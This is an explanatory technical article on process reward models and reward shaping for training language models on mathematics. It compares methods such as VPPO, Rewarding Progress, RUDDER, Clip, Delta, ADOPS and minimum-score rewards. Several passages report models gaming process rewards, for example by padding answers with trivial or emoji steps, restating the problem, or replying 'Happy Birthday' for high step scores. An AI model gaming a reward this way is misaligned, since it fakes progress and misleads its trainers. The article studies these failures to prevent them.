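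When VPPO's first version rewarded the complete correct beginning of an answer, the model began to divide its reasoning into many tiny steps. The total bonus can't explain most of this, because a wrong answer earns 0.5 whether its correct beginning has one step or twenty. But the training algorithm gives credit of 0.5 to every token in the rewarded beginning and none to the tokens after it. If the model splits a long faulty step into several short ones, the pieces before the mistake count as correct, so more tokens receive credit. Liu and colleagues reduced the problem by leaving the last part of the correct beginning unrewarded. This part has as many tokens as the prompt, a length they chose because it worked best.

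The experiments compared VPPO with GRPO, which used only the outcome reward, and with two other ways of using process reward models. One adds the average step score to the outcome reward. The other gives a wrong answer a small reward that rises with the share of steps before its first mistake. The figures are average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO | Average step score | Share of steps before mistake | VPPO |
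|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7% | 31.8% | 32.4% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6% | 35.2% | 35.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, without thinking mode | 42.9% | 39.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% |

The method with average step scores fails the condition badly. It weights the average score by 0.8 and correctness by 0.2, which is equivalent to α = 4. A wrong answer therefore receives a higher reward than a correct one if its average score is more than 0.25 higher. For example, a wrong answer with an average of 0.9 receives 0.72, while a correct one with an average of 0.6 receives 0.48 + 0.2 = 0.68. This method was less accurate than GRPO for all three models, though the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap came from such reversals.

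The method based on the share of steps easily meets the condition. With the settings that Liu and colleagues report, every correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns at most about 0.00005. But this method was also less accurate than GRPO for both base models, so its lower accuracy must come from how training uses the reward, not from a change in the best policy.

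## Step rewards whose total follows the outcome

The total bonus can differ between finished answers without changing the best policy if it rises and falls with the outcome reward. One way to do this is to reward each step for how much it changes the chance of success. Another is to spread the outcome reward over the steps of the answer instead of giving it all at the end.

### Rewarding a change in the chance of success

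Take a fixed language model and let Φ(h) be the probability that it reaches a correct answer when it continues from the prefix h. A finished answer leaves nothing to continue, so Φ(y) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the same as R(y). If each step earns the change in Φ, the total bonus is B(y) = R(y) − Φ(x), and the return is

R(y) + αB(y) = (1 + α)R(y) − αΦ(x).

The last term is the same for every answer to the prompt, so the bonus multiplies all differences in outcome by 1 + α. Every policy therefore keeps its rank, however large α is.

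In the 17 × 6 example, suppose the fixed model starts with A or B equally often. After A it finishes correctly 80% of the time. After C it does so 60% of the time, and otherwise writes the bogus check D. Its chance of success from the prompt is then 0.7.

| Step | Chance before | Chance after | Step reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| x to A | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A to A1 (correct) | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| A to A2 (wrong) | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |
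| x to B | 0.7 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| B to C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| C to C1 (correct) | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 |
| C to D | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
| D to D1 (wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rewards add up to 0.3 for A1 and C1 and to −0.7 for A2 and D1. Line D, which the imagined grader scored 0.8, now lowers the total by 0.6.

The intermediate values cancel, so they don't have to be accurate. Only an error at the finished answer changes the ranking.

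### When a trained scorer supplies the last value

Estimating Φ by sampling many completions from every prefix takes a lot of computation, so developers often train a scorer to predict Φ. If that scorer also rates the finished answers, the total bonus is its rating of the answer minus its rating of the prompt, and either rating can be wrong.

Suppose the scorer gives 0.7 to A1, 0.2 to A2, 0.6 to C1 and 0.95 to D1. D1 gets the highest rating because its extra check looks careful. A1 now beats C1 for every α above zero. If we leave out the constant for the prompt, D1 returns 0.95α and A1 returns 1 + 0.7α, so D1, which is wrong, has the highest return once α is above 4. With ratings between 0 and 1, any α below 1 prevents a wrong answer from beating a correct one. A better remedy is to take the last value from the program that checks the answer and use the scorer only for unfinished text.

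The last value also has to match the outcome reward the trainer gives. *ProbePO* (2026), which estimates values at a few points inside each answer, includes an experiment where a wrong result in the required format gets 0.1 and an answer with no result in that format gets 0. The values there estimate the expected reward, which differs slightly from the probability of success.

### Provers in *Rewarding Progress*

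The best-known use of these differences is in *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024), which calls the fixed model the prover. At the time, process reward models with automatic labels had improved reinforcement learning by only 1 to 2% over outcome rewards.

A prover is useful only if its chance of success varies between the steps the model in training might write. A prover that nearly always succeeds, or nearly always fails, gives every step a reward close to zero. To adjust the prover's strength, Setlur and colleagues allow a model K attempts from each prefix and count a success if any attempt is correct. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of K succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. Suppose p is 0.1 after one step and 0.2 after another. Four attempts widen the gap from 0.1 to about 0.25, while 32 attempts shrink it to about 0.03. Four attempts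 worked best when they used the rewards to guide a 2-billion-parameter model's search for answers.

For reinforcement learning, they trained Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on mathematics problems. A separate scorer learned to predict the prover's chance of success from over 300,000 prefixes, each labelled using 20 sampled completions. Accuracy ended more than 7% higher than with the outcome reward alone, and the models needed about a sixth as much training to match that baseline. The 2-billion model was the better prover for both models, although they soon outperformed it during training. The answers had at most 512 tokens, so the experiment provides little evidence about reasoning that runs to tens of thousands of tokens.

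The best bonus weights were large, at 5 for the smaller model and 3 for the larger. If the return included the scorer's rating of the finished answer, then with a weight of 5, a wrong answer rated just over 0.2 higher than a correct one would earn a higher return. But Setlur and colleagues train with a different rule, which credits a step with the current model's chance of success after it, plus α times that step's own change in the prover's chance of success, and leaves out the changes on later steps.

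The prover has influence only because the rule omits the later changes. If the rule included them, the changes from the prefix h onward would add up to R(y) − Φ(h). Since Φ(h) is the same for every possible next step, the bonus would on average rank those steps as the outcome does. Without the later changes, a model that can already finish correctly from both A and B still gets more credit for A, because the prover does better from there. The factor of 1 + α therefore doesn't describe this method. With exact values, though, a step that rules out success gets the lowest credit from both the outcome and the bonus, because the prover can't succeed from there either.

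Using the model in training as its own prover doesn't help. The credit for a step would be (1 + α) times the model's chance of success after the step, minus α times its chance before. The subtracted term is again the same for every possible next step, so the update has the same direction as with the outcome alone.

In an appendix, Setlur and colleagues report rewarding the prover's chance of success itself instead of the change in that chance. The model learned to begin every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". Restating the question makes no progress, but a strong prover can still succeed afterwards, so the step earned a high reward. They point out that the two rewards would be equivalent if the algorithm compared all possible next steps at once, and they attribute the failure to the noise of learning from samples. An algorithm that summed these rewards over the answer would have a worse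 problem, because each restatement would add to the total. In the running example, where the prompt has a value of 0.7, three restatements would earn about 2.1.

They said that errors in the trained scorer limit their method, and suggested sampling completions during training instead. SHAPE, the method with the length tax, does this. Ai and colleagues also vary the credit within each segment according to how uncertain the model was at each token.

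### Paying the outcome in instalments

If a trainer replaces R with step rewards that sum to R, every answer keeps the same return. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, call this reward redistribution. They define two decision processes as return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both. Two such processes must have the same optimal policies. *RUDDER* also allows the expected return in one process to be an increasing function of the expected return in the other, which covers the factor of 1 + α above.

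Any step rewards can become a redistribution of the outcome reward if the last step's reward is set to the outcome minus the rewards already given. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) does this for the turns of a conversation by setting the potential to zero at both ends. With the imagined grader's scores, A1 would receive 0.5 and then 0.5, while D1 would receive 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and then −2.1. These are the repaired bonuses from the discussion of terminal potentials, with the outcome reward added on the last step.

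All such splits have the same best policies, but some make learning easier. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a split optimal if, after every action, the expected sum of later rewards is zero. The immediate reward then contains everything the agent can expect to gain or lose from the action. They prove that this holds when each reward is, on average, the difference between consecutive action values:

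q(current state and action) − q(previous state and action),

where q is the expected final reward under the current policy. The first action receives its whole value.

If the fixed model in the example is the current policy, line A gets a reward of 0.8, followed by 0.2 for A1 or −0.8 for A2, so the expected reward after A is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. These step rewards are the value differences in the table, with the prompt's value of 0.7 added to the first step so that the totals are exactly 1 and 0. Once the policy changes, the expected later rewards are no longer zero, but the totals are still 1 and 0.

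In general, these rewards depend on the previous state as well as the current one, so the theory can't assume that rewards are Markov. This extension is unnecessary for text, because each prefix contains the one before it.

RUDDER trains a recurrent network to predict the final return at every step and gives the agent the change in prediction as a reward. Because the predictions are imperfect, it adds a final reward equal to the actual return minus the rewards already given. On 52 Atari games, RUDDER's final score was higher than the baseline's in 29 and lower in 23. The gains were clearest in games such as Bowling, where the reward arrives long after the actions that led to it.

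The appendix also presents potential-based shaping as a special case of redistribution. It subtracts a constant from all potentials so that the added rewards sum to zero. But the formula for this constant contains the potential of the last state, so finished answers with different potentials need different constants. Without discounting, the formula also divides by zero. The appendix's other suggestion, adding a single new initial state and a single new final state, does work.

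### Splitting a reward model's score

Many language models learn from human preferences instead of a checker. A reward model, trained on people's choices between answers, gives each finished answer a score, and that score is the outcome reward. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide it according to attention, the weights that a transformer network places on different tokens as it processes text. Let wᵢ be the weight that the reward model's last layer gives to token i when it scores the answer, rescaled so that the weights sum to 1. Token i then earns

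βwᵢr,

where r is the answer's score, and the last token also earns (1 − β)r. The total is r for every β between 0 and 1.

The optimal policies therefore stay the same, but the paper's proof gives a different reason. It uses the potential r × (sum of the weights so far) and cites the 1999 theorem. This potential depends on how the answer will end, so it isn't a function of the prefix, and at the end it equals r instead of zero. The method is safe because the shares sum to the score. That argument also covers β = 1, which the paper's proof leaves out. (Shares that depend on the finished answer can still bias some training algorithms.)

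Chan and colleagues compared three ways of paying the same total on three tasks. The figures are average rewards during training.

| Task and model in training | All at the end | Equal shares | Attention shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, GPT-2 | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries, GPT-J | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue, OpenLLaMA | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

Splitting the reward equally among tokens gives no information about which tokens matter, yet it produced most of the gain in dialogue. It also kept training stable on film reviews of up to 160 tokens, where runs with a single final reward often failed. Some of the benefit therefore comes simply from spreading the reward out.

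Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, pay each token the change it makes in the reward model's score:

score(prompt and answer up to token t) − score(prompt and answer up to token t − 1).

The step rewards add up to the score of the finished answer minus the score of the bare prompt. The same formula applied to the trained scorer that put D1 first, but there the outcome reward came from a checker whose results could differ from the scorer's. Here the scorer defines the outcome, so the two can't differ. The scorer may still not reflect what people want, and redistributing its score across the steps doesn't change that.

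Li and colleagues used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to train several models to answer questions from the Nectar dataset and to summarise Reddit posts. They measured the average reward on test prompts.

| Task and model | All at the end | Attention shares | Score differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, LLaMA-7B | 1.46 | −0.43 | 3.48 |
| Questions, LLaMA3-8B | 3.97 | 2.48 | 5.63 |
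| Summaries, LLaMA-7B | 0.218 | 0.151 | 0.222 |
| Summaries, LLaMA3-8B | 1.88 | 1.68 | 1.99 |

Attention shares did worse than a single final reward in all four cases, the reverse of what Chan and colleagues found. Li and colleagues suspect that attention doesn't capture what each token contributes to the score. Since the methods have the same best policies, the differences must come from how well the models learned. The reward scores overstate some of the gains. When GPT-4 compared summaries from the trained LLaMA3 models with those from the starting model, it preferred the trained model's summary 78.5% of the time for training on score differences and 79.0% for training on a final reward.

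In another test, they added random noise to every token's reward and subtracted the total noise from the last token's reward. Training with these rewards still worked better than training with a single final reward when the noise was as large as the usual variation between tokens. They caution that token-level credit can't accurately reward whole steps of reasoning, so gains in mathematics and programming are difficult.

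Later methods address some of these weaknesses. Attention weights are never negative, so all tokens in an answer get credit of the same sign. *SCAR* (2025) instead uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory that credits each part with its average contribution to different combinations of the others. This lets it penalise a harmful phrase in a good answer. It reports higher rewards than those achieved with attention shares on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue tasks. *RREDCoT* (2026) applies RUDDER's optimal split to segments of a reasoning model's answer, using reference answers to estimate the values. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) divides the score among sentences and then tokens, but uses the shares only to weight the training signal for the whole answer.

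*AttnSR* (2026), a method for agents that act over many steps, also uses attention, but it keeps the full outcome reward and adds signed step rewards. The step rewards depend on a measure of confidence as well as on the outcome, so two equally successful runs can receive different totals and may not both remain optimal.

### What comparisons of finished answers can identify

A trainer can't use data about totals to distinguish between step rewards that have the same totals. This limits what the trainer can learn from human preferences. In the Bradley–Terry model, people's choices depend only on differences in total reward, so even unlimited comparisons between answers to one prompt determine the totals only up to an added constant.

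The running tree has eight step rewards and four finished answers. Comparisons of finished answers fix the three differences between the four totals, which leaves five numbers free: the potentials of A, B, C and D, and the constant. For example, we can add 100 to the reward for the bogus check D and subtract 100 from the reward for the line after it. No comparison would reveal the change, but a search program that used the step rewards to pick promising unfinished answers would now pick D.

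Skalse and colleagues prove the general result for discounted decision processes. Comparisons of complete runs determine the reward of every step that can occur, up to potential-based shaping. The shaping must give terminal states potential zero and all starting states the same potential, k. The starting states share k because the comparisons include runs with different starts. If people only compare answers to the same prompt, each prompt can have its own k. Exact numerical scores for complete runs would force k to be zero but still leave the intermediate potentials free.

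People who never made mistakes would reveal less about the reward. In the Bradley–Terry model, people choose the worse answer more often when the two answers are close in reward, so the error rate shows how large the gap is. Without errors, we would learn only the order of the answers. If someone always prefers A1 to A2 and A2 to D1, we still don't know whether they would take A2 for certain over an even chance of A1 or D1. Skalse and colleagues show that choices between such gambles would determine the reward up to the same shaping and a positive scale factor.

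Comparisons of fragments, including single steps, would give much more information about the rewards. In theory, they determine the reward of every possible step, since a person could compare one line with another or with no line at all. The proof assumes unlimited data and errors that follow the model exactly. It also assumes that people judge a fragment only by the rewards inside it. If someone prefers line B to line A because B looks likely to lead to a correct answer, a model that treats the choice as a comparison of immediate rewards would wrongly count that expected success as part of B's immediate reward.

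The same ambiguity affects the score differences in RED. Its reward model was trained on comparisons of finished answers, so the human data don't determine its scores for unfinished ones. Two reward models could give every finished answer the same score and still credit different tokens. The best policies would be the same under both, but training might reach them much sooner with one than with the other.

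## Process reward models measured, and ways to correct them

When a real process reward model's step scores are added up, the total rarely follows the outcome exactly, and training can widen the gap because the language model being trained writes more of whatever scores well. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave an early account of this in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics problems. A correct answer earned 5 points, and a process reward model added a score between 0 and 1 for every step.

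The process reward model was trained on automatic labels. A language model tried eight times to finish the solution from each prefix, and the last step in the prefix counted as correct if any attempt reached the right result. An empty remark can easily pass this test, because it makes the problem no harder to solve.

During training, the model learned to write many short steps. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote "Understand pattern" (scored 0.98), "Establish formula" (0.96) and "Solve" (0.93), and eventually steps of a single word or emoji. The answer had a return of 146.42. Its last steps scored just 0.12 to 0.20, but they still added to the total because no score is negative. Forty-two steps at 0.12 each add more to the return than a correct result does.

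Gao and colleagues confirmed the incentive by editing a correct solution. They appended lines such as "Step done." or repeated a step from the middle, and both changes raised the total reward well above the original's. They also tried penalizing each step, but the padded versions still scored higher.

### Clip and Delta

They proposed two rules to limit what padding can earn. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces any positive result with zero:

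min(r − η, 0).

A step that scores above the threshold gets zero reward and a step below it gets a negative reward, so adding a step can never raise the total.

Delta pays each step its own score minus the score of the next step. The last step earns nothing, because the outcome reward already covers it, and the step before it keeps its full score. For an answer of n steps with scores r₁ to rₙ, the total is

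(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + … + (rₙ₋₂ − rₙ₋₁) + rₙ₋₁ + 0 = r₁.

Only the first step's score remains. An answer with a single step gets no bonus, because its first step is also its last. Here are the totals in the 17 × 6 example, with η = 0.7 for Clip.

| Finished answer | Scores | Plain sum | Clip | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (correct) | 0.5, 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| A2 (wrong) | 0.5, 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.7 | 0.5 |
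| C1 (correct) | 0.6, 0.7, 0.6 | 1.9 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| D1 (wrong) | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 3.0 | −0.1 | 0.6 |

Delta fails the first part of the exact condition, which requires all correct answers to have the same total. A1 and C1 open with different lines, so C1 is the only optimal answer for every bonus weight α above zero. But the totals differ by at most 1 when scores lie between 0 and 1, so no wrong answer can be optimal if α is below 1. Gao and colleagues weighted the step rewards by 1 and the outcome by 5, equivalent to α = 0.2. A correct answer therefore remains optimal under Delta, but the bonus favours answers whose first line scores highly. After that line, the total is fixed as long as the answer continues, so the bonus no longer affects which continuation is best.

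Clip has no such bound, because penalties can accumulate. In a correct answer with 20 lines that each score 0.6, the penalties total −2. With α = 1, that answer returns −1, less than the 0 returned by a wrong answer whose lines all score above 0.7. With α = 0.2, the correct answer would need more than 50 such lines to return less than the wrong one.

Gao and colleagues measured accuracy on MATH in two ways, by having the model choose the most probable token each time and by sampling tokens according to their probabilities. The plain process reward did so much damage that they report its result after one pass through the training data, compared with five for the other trained models.

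| Training reward | Most probable tokens | Sampled tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Outcome only | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Outcome and plain process reward | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| Outcome and Clip | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| Outcome and Delta | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| Outcome, Clip and Delta | 31.4% | 28.2% |

Rescaling the process rewards by standard normalisation only delayed the damage. When the model always chose the most probable token, its accuracy was 29.7% after two passes and 12.4% after five.

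Clip and Delta prevent the damage but add little to the accuracy achieved with the outcome reward alone. Across six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, using both rules changed accuracy by −0.4 to +0.9 percentage points compared with the outcome reward alone when the models always chose the most probable token. When they sampled tokens instead, accuracy rose by 0.4 to 1.8 points. The paper gives no error ranges, so the smallest differences may be noise.

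### A test on 84,000 labelled answers

In 2026, Forbes and colleagues measured the incentive without training a model. They used a dataset that Zeng, Zhang and colleagues built for *VersaPRM* (2025) from 5,750 college-level multiple-choice questions in MMLU-Pro. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 step-by-step answers to each question, and 84,098 answers remained after the researchers removed those that were too long or had no readable result.

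A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, was then given the correct result and used to find the first bad step in each answer. Every step before the bad one got +1, the bad step got −1, and the researchers discarded everything after it. If the model found no bad step, every step got +1. Zeng and colleagues checked a sample by hand and estimated that about 75% of the answers were labelled correctly.

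These labels reward length. A wrong answer with seven good steps before its first mistake returns 7 − 1 = 6, while a correct answer with four good steps returns 5.

Forbes and colleagues added the outcome reward to the sum of the labels and found the answer with the highest return for each question. They then sorted the answers into four groups. A true positive is best by the outcome reward and has the highest return, while a true negative is lower on both. A false positive has the highest return despite a lower outcome reward, and a false negative is best by the outcome reward but no longer has the highest return. They repeated the test with Delta and with two corrections of their own, mean subtraction and ADOPS.

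| Group | Original labels | Delta | Mean subtraction | ADOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive | 7.4% | 51.6% | 52.2% | 52.2% |
| False positive | 3.2% | 13.5% | 0% | 0% |
| True negative | 44.6% | 34.2% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| False negative | 44.8% | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |

About three in ten of the answers with the highest return for their question are wrong, since false positives make up 3.2% of the data and true and false positives together make up 10.6%. The 3.2% looks small because each question has about 15 answers, and usually only one or two share the highest return.

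The 44.8% of false negatives overstates the problem, because it includes correct answers that rank below another correct answer. If eight correct answers to a question have different numbers of steps, the longest may come first, and the other seven then count as false negatives. The table doesn't separate this tie-breaking from cases in which a wrong answer comes first, but it allows a rough estimate. There are about 2,700 false positives, so a wrong answer comes first for at most 47% of the questions. If correct answers were spread evenly over all the questions, tie-breaking on the remaining ones would account for at least 20 of the 44.8 percentage points. The true figure is probably higher, because a wrong answer is most likely to come first where few of the answers are correct.

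Delta's false positives are harder to explain. With this dataset's labels, a correct answer of several steps returns 2 if the labeller approved its first step, while a wrong answer returns at most 1. A wrong answer can therefore come first only if the sample contains no such correct answer. This most likely happens when all the sampled answers to a question are wrong. Every wrong answer with an approved first step then returns 1 and ties for first place without having beaten a correct answer. Forbes and colleagues do not explain how they treated these questions. If they are the main cause, the 13.5% overstates the fault in Delta, because a model would still get a higher return if it found a correct answer with a good first step. The 0.6% of false negatives is easier to explain, since a correct answer falls behind when the labeller rejects its first step.

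Mean subtraction makes every total bonus zero, so the return equals the outcome reward whatever the labels are. Its zeros in the test therefore follow from arithmetic and confirm only that the formula works as intended.

A fixed dataset also can't show what a model would learn. The test may understate the problem, because Llama wrote these answers without any reward for pleasing the labeller, so they are unlikely to contain padding like that in Gao and colleagues' experiment. The labeller also had the correct result, which a process reward model normally doesn't have, and a real process reward model would keep scoring steps after the first mistake. But even if a wrong answer has a higher return, a model wouldn't necessarily find it during training or learn to prefer it.

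### Subtracting the mean

The simpler correction subtracts an answer's average step reward from the reward for each step, so the adjusted rewards add up to zero.

| Finished answer | Original rewards | Mean | Adjusted rewards (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (correct) | 0.5, 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.05, −0.05 |
| A2 (wrong) | 0.5, 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.15, −0.15 |
| C1 (correct) | 0.6, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.63 | −0.03, 0.07, −0.03 |
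| D1 (wrong) | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.75 | −0.15, −0.05, 0.05, 0.15 |

The returns are 1 for A1 and C1 and 0 for A2 and D1. If the model pads an answer, the new lines change the mean and therefore every adjusted reward, but the total stays at zero. A zero total satisfies the exact condition for every outcome reward and every bonus weight. But a line's reward now depends on what follows it. Line A earns 0.05 when A1 follows and 0.15 when A2 follows, so the trainer can compute its reward only after the answer is complete.

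The method is a form of generalized reward matching (GRM), which *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) introduced for agents that receive exploration bonuses. GRM subtracts each bonus exactly once in total, either whole or in parts. One schedule subtracts all the bonuses at the last step, and another subtracts each bonus a fixed number of steps after it was given. Mean subtraction divides each reward into equal parts and subtracts one part at every step of the answer. Some parts are therefore subtracted before the step that earned the reward, which the 2024 rules forbade. The 2026 paper drops that rule because a trainer has the complete answer before computing any rewards.

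The schedule for taking back bonuses can greatly affect learning, even though the total is always zero. In the grid with the key and the door, simply taking them back at the end kept the agent from learning the task. With the largest exploration bonus, and each bonus taken back ten steps later, the agent needed about 38 steps per episode, compared with 62 for the unrepaired bonus, and settled on its route in about a fifth of the training time. These results come from a small game, and Forbes and colleagues have not shown that mean subtraction helps a language model learn.

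### ADOPS: changing only what is necessary

Making all the totals equal also removes harmless differences. Suppose the step rewards add up to 1 for every correct answer and 0 for every wrong one. This bonus agrees with the outcome reward, but mean subtraction reduces both totals to zero. Action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping, or ADOPS, leaves such a bonus unchanged. It changes a reward only when a wrong answer would otherwise match or beat the best correct ones, or when correct answers would no longer tie.

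The version for language models needs three quantities at each step from a prefix h. F is the reward for the step, U is the sum of the rewards that the answer collects after it, and U* is the largest sum that a correct answer can collect from h onwards. If that sum is negative, U* is set to zero, and the calculation below also uses zero where no correct answer can follow. With α = 1, ADOPS adds to F

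- max(0, U* − U − F) if the finished answer is correct;
- min(0, 1 + U* − U − F − ε) if it is wrong, where ε is a tiny positive number.

We can apply this to the tree in our running example, working backwards from the last step of each answer so that U includes any later adjustments. C1 has the highest total of any correct answer, 1.9. A1 has only 0.9, so we add 1.9 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.0 to the reward for its first step, and the two correct answers tie again.

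D1 needs a deduction. From C, a correct answer can earn 0.6 in step rewards and 1 for its result. The step to D earns 0.8, and the line after it earns 0.9. The adjustment is therefore 1 + 0.6 − 0.9 − 0.8 − ε = −0.1 − ε, which reduces the reward for the bogus check from 0.8 to just under 0.7. No other step's reward needs to change.

| Finished answer | Original total | ADOPS total | New return |
|---|---|---|---|
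| A1 (correct) | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| A2 (wrong) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| C1 (correct) | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| D1 (wrong) | 3.0 | 2.9 − ε | 2.9 − ε |

A1 and C1 are again the only optimal answers, so ADOPS meets the exact condition for this outcome reward. But D1 scores only ε less. With the bonus, a policy that always writes D1 gets a return of almost 2.9 even though it is always wrong, while one that writes A1 and A2 equally often is right half the time and gets 1.8. Mean subtraction avoids this because it preserves the ranking of all policies.

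ADOPS also requires U*, the highest total a correct answer can collect, but a trainer sees only the answers the model has sampled. If a later sample contains a correct answer with a higher total, the earlier adjustments were too small for correct answers and too strict for wrong ones.

The evidence that ADOPS helps an agent learn comes from a game. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested an earlier version, which relies on learned estimates of future rewards, in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game where points are rare. An agent that had to return its exploration bonuses at the end of the episode never scored. Episodes could last 4,500 steps with γ = 0.99, and a bonus from the first step has to be divided by γ once for every step until its return. The final deduction could therefore reach about 10¹⁹. (Mean subtraction for text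 avoids this growth because it assumes γ = 1.)

Returning each bonus one step later worked better, but still scored below the unrepaired bonus. All three versions of ADOPS beat the earlier methods that protect the optimal policy. One version, which introduced the correction gradually during training, also beat the unrepaired bonus by a statistically significant margin. The 2025 paper attributes the advantage to letting the total bonus depend on what the agent does. That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate this effect, since the methods also differ in the timing and size of the rewards.

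### Sums, averages and minima in training

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) compared summed process rewards with a corrected version while training a language model. The correction sets an answer's value to the score of its lowest-scoring step. The code multiplies each step's score by a weight that is much larger for low scores, so the weighted scores add up to roughly the minimum.

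Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on about 8,000 math problems, using a process reward model trained on human labels. Some runs used only the process reward model's scores, while others added an outcome reward on a tenth of the problems. The figures are average accuracy on five math benchmarks.

| Training reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.5% |
| Summed step scores, with or without some outcome rewards | about 30% |
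| Outcome only | 48.3% |
| Minimum step score | 49.3% |
| Minimum step score and outcome rewards on a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

Both runs with summed scores collapsed at training step 25, and the table shows their accuracy at step 80. For the other trained models, it shows the accuracy of the best version saved during training. Training with the minimum took about 30% as many steps as training with the outcome reward to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500, one of the benchmarks. The best method's 5-point lead over the outcome reward is less secure than it looks, because 4.5 of those points come from one small benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60% to 82.5%.

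Cheng and colleagues illustrate the collapse with an answer that starts with three steps of general thinking and then makes mistakes in the solution. The process reward model gave the thinking high scores and the faulty steps low ones. When the rewards were summed, training made the thinking more likely and the solution less likely, until the model only planned and never solved anything. When the minimum was used instead, every step of this answer became less likely, especially the first mistake.

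Using the minimum step score stops good steps from making up for a bad one, but it does not satisfy the exact condition. In the running tree, the lowest scores are 0.4 for A1, 0.2 for A2, and 0.6 for both C1 and D1. Without an outcome reward, the wrong answer D1 ties with C1 for first place, ahead of the correct answer A1. With an outcome reward and scores between 0 and 1, any α below 1 keeps the wrong answers below the correct ones, but C1 still beats A1.

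In the experiment, training on the process reward model's scores alone also failed eventually. At step 270, the minimum score rose while correctness fell sharply. The language model had learned to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to write nothing. The process reward model scores each step without access to later ones, so it gave these replies high scores even though no solution followed. The run with outcome rewards on a tenth of the problems stayed stable.

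Averaging the step scores removes the direct reward for each extra step, but a model can still offset a bad step's low score by adding easy steps. *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (2026) compares the average step score with the minimum on medical questions. With the average, the process reward approached its maximum of 1.0, but accuracy ended 0.9 points below the untrained model's. With the minimum, accuracy stayed above the untrained model's. Agrawal (2026), in *VeriGate*, likewise found that training directly on combined process scores raised those scores while a separate verifier's scores stayed flat.

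An outcome reward doesn't always prevent this. In an experiment in *ScalePRM* (2025), the reward was weighted 40% on the average step score and 60% on a verdict on the whole answer, and the number of steps still rose throughout training. Another method in the same paper divides the step rewards by the number of steps. A model trained with this method and no further penalty put its whole solution into a single step.

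## What training algorithms do with step rewards

A training algorithm samples a few answers rather than comparing the summed rewards of all possible answers. It gives each token in the sampled answers a credit and makes tokens with high credit more likely. If a token's credit includes all the rewards that follow it, a bonus with the same total for every answer does not change the average direction of training. But several common ways of computing credit leave some rewards out or adjust them first. With these methods, such a bonus can change what the model learns.

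### The potential as a baseline

Most reinforcement learning for language models uses policy gradients. For each sampled token, the trainer computes the parameter change that would make that token more probable, scales that change by the token's credit, and applies it. Negative credit therefore makes the token less probable. In the simplest version, every token's credit is the return of the whole answer.

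The trainer can also use the reward-to-go, which leaves out rewards earned before the token. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) show in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* that leaving out these rewards does not change the average update. The earlier rewards are already fixed when the model chooses the token, so they add the same number to the credit of every choice. Their contribution to the update averages to zero because the probabilities of the choices always add up to 1.

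For the same reason, the trainer can subtract any number that depends only on the prefix, which is called a baseline. A potential-based bonus with zero terminal potentials does exactly this. From a prefix h onwards, the undiscounted step rewards add up to 0 − Φ(h), so the reward-to-go is

R(y) − αΦ(h).

In the 17 × 6 example, suppose the model has reached C and writes C1 with probability 0.6 and the bogus check D with probability 0.4. Suppose also that one parameter controls this choice. In the usual parametrisation, the update is 0.4 times the credit when the model samples C1 and −0.6 times the credit when it samples D. With α = 1, three potentials for C give these results:

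| Potential of C | Credit for C1 | Credit for D | Average update | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no bonus) | 1 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.038 |
| 0.6 (chance of success) | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.24 | 0.010 |
| 1.3 (grader's running total) | −0.3 | −1.3 | 0.24 | 0.194 |

The average update is the same in every row, so on average this bonus directs the model towards correct answers no more than the outcome reward does. If the model almost never succeeds, the average update stays close to zero with or without the bonus. The chance of success cuts the variance to a quarter, while the grader's total makes it five times as large, so the trainer would need about five times as many samples for the same precision.

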